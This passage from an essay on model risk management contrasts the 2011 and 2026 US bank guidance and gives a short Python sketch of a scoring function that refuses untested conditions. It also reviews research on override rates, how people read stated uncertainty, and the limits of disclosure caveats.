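Even so, its first big test went badly. In January 2012, nine months after the guidance came out, JPMorgan's investment office adopted a new value-at-risk model, and its reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. The bank's independent reviewers had approved the model. An internal inquiry later found that staff ran it by copying data between spreadsheets and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average. The office lost more than $6 billion that year. The formula was a coding error,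 but a reviewer with real authority should have questioned a sudden halving of measured risk.

Banks still took the guidance seriously. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) described significant repercussions for firms that didn't comply. That changed on 17 April 2026, when the three agencies replaced the guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026).

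| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Spreadsheets | Users' own spreadsheets "particularly prone to model risk" | Simple spreadsheet arithmetic doesn't count as a model |
| Documentation | Evidence for all modelling choices | "Adequate" documentation, in one short paragraph |
| Banks it is mainly for | At the FDIC, usually those above $1 billion in assets | Those above $30 billion |
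| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

Supervisors will no longer criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The new text keeps the idea of effective challenge and advises extra analysis before a bank uses a model for a new purpose. The agencies have a reasonable case for more flexibility, because annual review is too frequent for a stable model of little importance and not frequent enough for one whose inputs change every month.

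Excluding generative and agentic AI because such models are new and changing fast is harder to defend, since assumptions stop holding soonest under those conditions. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans to ask banks and others for information about AI and withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

The 2011 guidance usefully suggested keeping a record of overrides, the cases in which people reject a model's output. If people often override the model and their decisions turn out better, the model probably needs revision. An override record can also expose an assumption that the model's makers never noticed. In a Medicare pilot in Texas, for example, an AI system approved 62% of requests for treatment, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, according to Nonalgorithmic. The clinicians reversed about 58% of the cases the system hadn't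 approved (22 out of every 38). The public learned of these figures only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

### Functions that refuse to answer

A programmer can build some conditions into the function that returns a score. This sketch in Python packages the test of 300 prompts, and it returns a result only for the conditions that the team tested:

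```python
TESTED = {"model": "March version", "language": "English", "turns": 1}
EXPIRES = date(2026, 9, 1)

def harmful_rate(use, today):
    if today > EXPIRES:
        raise ValueError("This test has expired.")
    for condition, tested in TESTED.items():
        if use[condition] != tested:
            raise ValueError(f"Not tested for this {condition}.")
    return {"low": 0.0, "high": 0.01, "confidence": 0.95, "prompts": 300}
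```

A manager who plans to release the product in Hindi or has switched to the June version gets an error instead of a green square. The function also returns a set of four values, so a zero never appears alone. If another program checks whether the result is below 5%, Python raises an error because it can't compare the four values with a single number, and the programmer has to decide which end of the range to use.

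Piorkowski and colleagues suggest that a summary metric should take account of its context. The function here returns a number only after the user describes the intended use. But it can't verify that description, and a programmer in a hurry can write "English" for every product. It also can't check whether the test prompts resembled live ones, whether the reviewer caught every harmful answer or whether the 300 prompts were independent. And it can't keep the assumptions attached once someone has copied "at most 1%" into a slide.

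The expiry date is a crude substitute for dynamic assurance, which monitors the system in use. If a company replaces its model every ten weeks, a test result that expires after a year will cover about five versions. Tying the result to the version, as the sketch also does, is better, though it doesn't help when the customers change but the model doesn't.

Checks on the range of each input have similar gaps. The PREVENT heart-risk calculator is for people aged 30 to 79. A 55-year-old man in China passes that check, yet PREVENT underestimated the risk of Chinese men by 29%. Ranges that are too narrow exclude patients the calculator was designed for. If a calculator has 20 independent inputs and accepts only the middle 95% of values for each, it will accept 36% of those patients (0.95²⁰). With the middle 99%, it will turn away 18% of them.

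People who meet too many refusals learn to get past them. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts in prescribing software. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often sensible, but the habit makes doctors more likely to miss an important one.

The design of the refusal makes a large difference to whether users override it. Web browsers warn users when a site's security certificate is invalid. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt reported that Chrome users continued past 70% of these warnings, while Firefox users continued past 33%. Firefox's warning took more steps to dismiss, but the two browsers also had different users, so design may not account for the whole gap. Felt and colleagues later redesigned the Chrome warning to make the safe choice more prominent, and many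 more people turned back, although most still didn't understand the danger. A check can therefore change what people do without teaching them the assumption behind it. That is acceptable if the check is right, but users can't tell when it is wrong.

### Whether readers use stated uncertainty

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that a numeric range lowers trust only slightly and that readers do recognise the figure as uncertain. Their five experiments involved 5,780 people, and one ran on the BBC News website. But the experiments measured what readers thought of the numbers, not whether readers made better decisions.

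Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc (2012) asked people to decide, night after night, whether to pay for salt to stop roads from freezing. Those who received the chance of freezing along with the forecast temperature made better decisions than those who received the temperature alone. The chance is useful because a manager can compare it with the costs. If salt costs $1,000 and an icy road costs $6,000, the manager should salt whenever the chance of freezing is above one in six. A forecast low just above freezing doesn't show whether the chance is that high.

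Confidence intervals are easy to misread. Rink Hoekstra and colleagues (2014) showed psychology researchers and students six false statements about a 95% interval. Both groups accepted more than three on average, and the researchers did little better than students who had never taken a statistics course. A function that always returns an interval will therefore prevent some mistakes but cause others. A manager is more likely to misread "0% to 1%" than "at most about 10,000 harmful outputs per million prompts, unless the test was unlucky or unrepresentative".

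The wording of uncertainty in an AI system's answers also matters. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. An impersonal version ("It's not clear, but") had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. People still relied on some wrong answers with the first-person wording.

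The participants in these experiments saw the uncertainty when they had to decide, and most had nothing to gain from ignoring it. A trader whose bonus depends on a low VaR has a reason to ignore it, and clearer wording will do little to change that.

### Caveats that protect only their makers

A more cynical view is that caveats mainly protect the people who write them. The maker adds a page of warnings that the user never reads, then can point to it if something goes wrong. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen (2014) tracked visitors to online software shops and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. If a rule let vendors put a tool's limits behind a link, ordinary users could easily open it just as rarely.

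Disclosure can even make people's judgments less accurate. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) paid advisers more when other people overestimated the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who had to disclose this gave even more inflated advice, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised didn't discount the advice enough, so their estimates were less accurate than those of people who got no disclosure. The experiment concerned conflicts of interest, so its result may not apply to technical assumptions. Still, a developer who has disclosed that a score "may not generalise to other settings" could feel freer to advertise it.

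The objection is strong against long, general warnings and much weaker against short, specific ones. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch (2009) tested both in a randomised trial with real drug advertisements. One group saw the usual page of fine print, which gave no figures they could use to choose between drugs. The other saw a "drug facts box" in its place, a table of how many people the drug had helped and harmed compared with a placebo or another treatment. When asked to choose between two heartburn drugs, 68% of those who saw the box picked the more effective one, compared with 31% of those who saw the fine print.

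A caveat like "Results may vary" applies to every test, so it can't help anyone choose between two models. "We tested only single questions in English" is more useful because it applies only to some tests, and a buyer with customers in Hindi can act on it. It also exposes the maker to more criticism, because a buyer can check the claim and ask why the company didn't test anything else. That is probably one reason why makers prefer vague caveats and voluntary documents contain so many of them.
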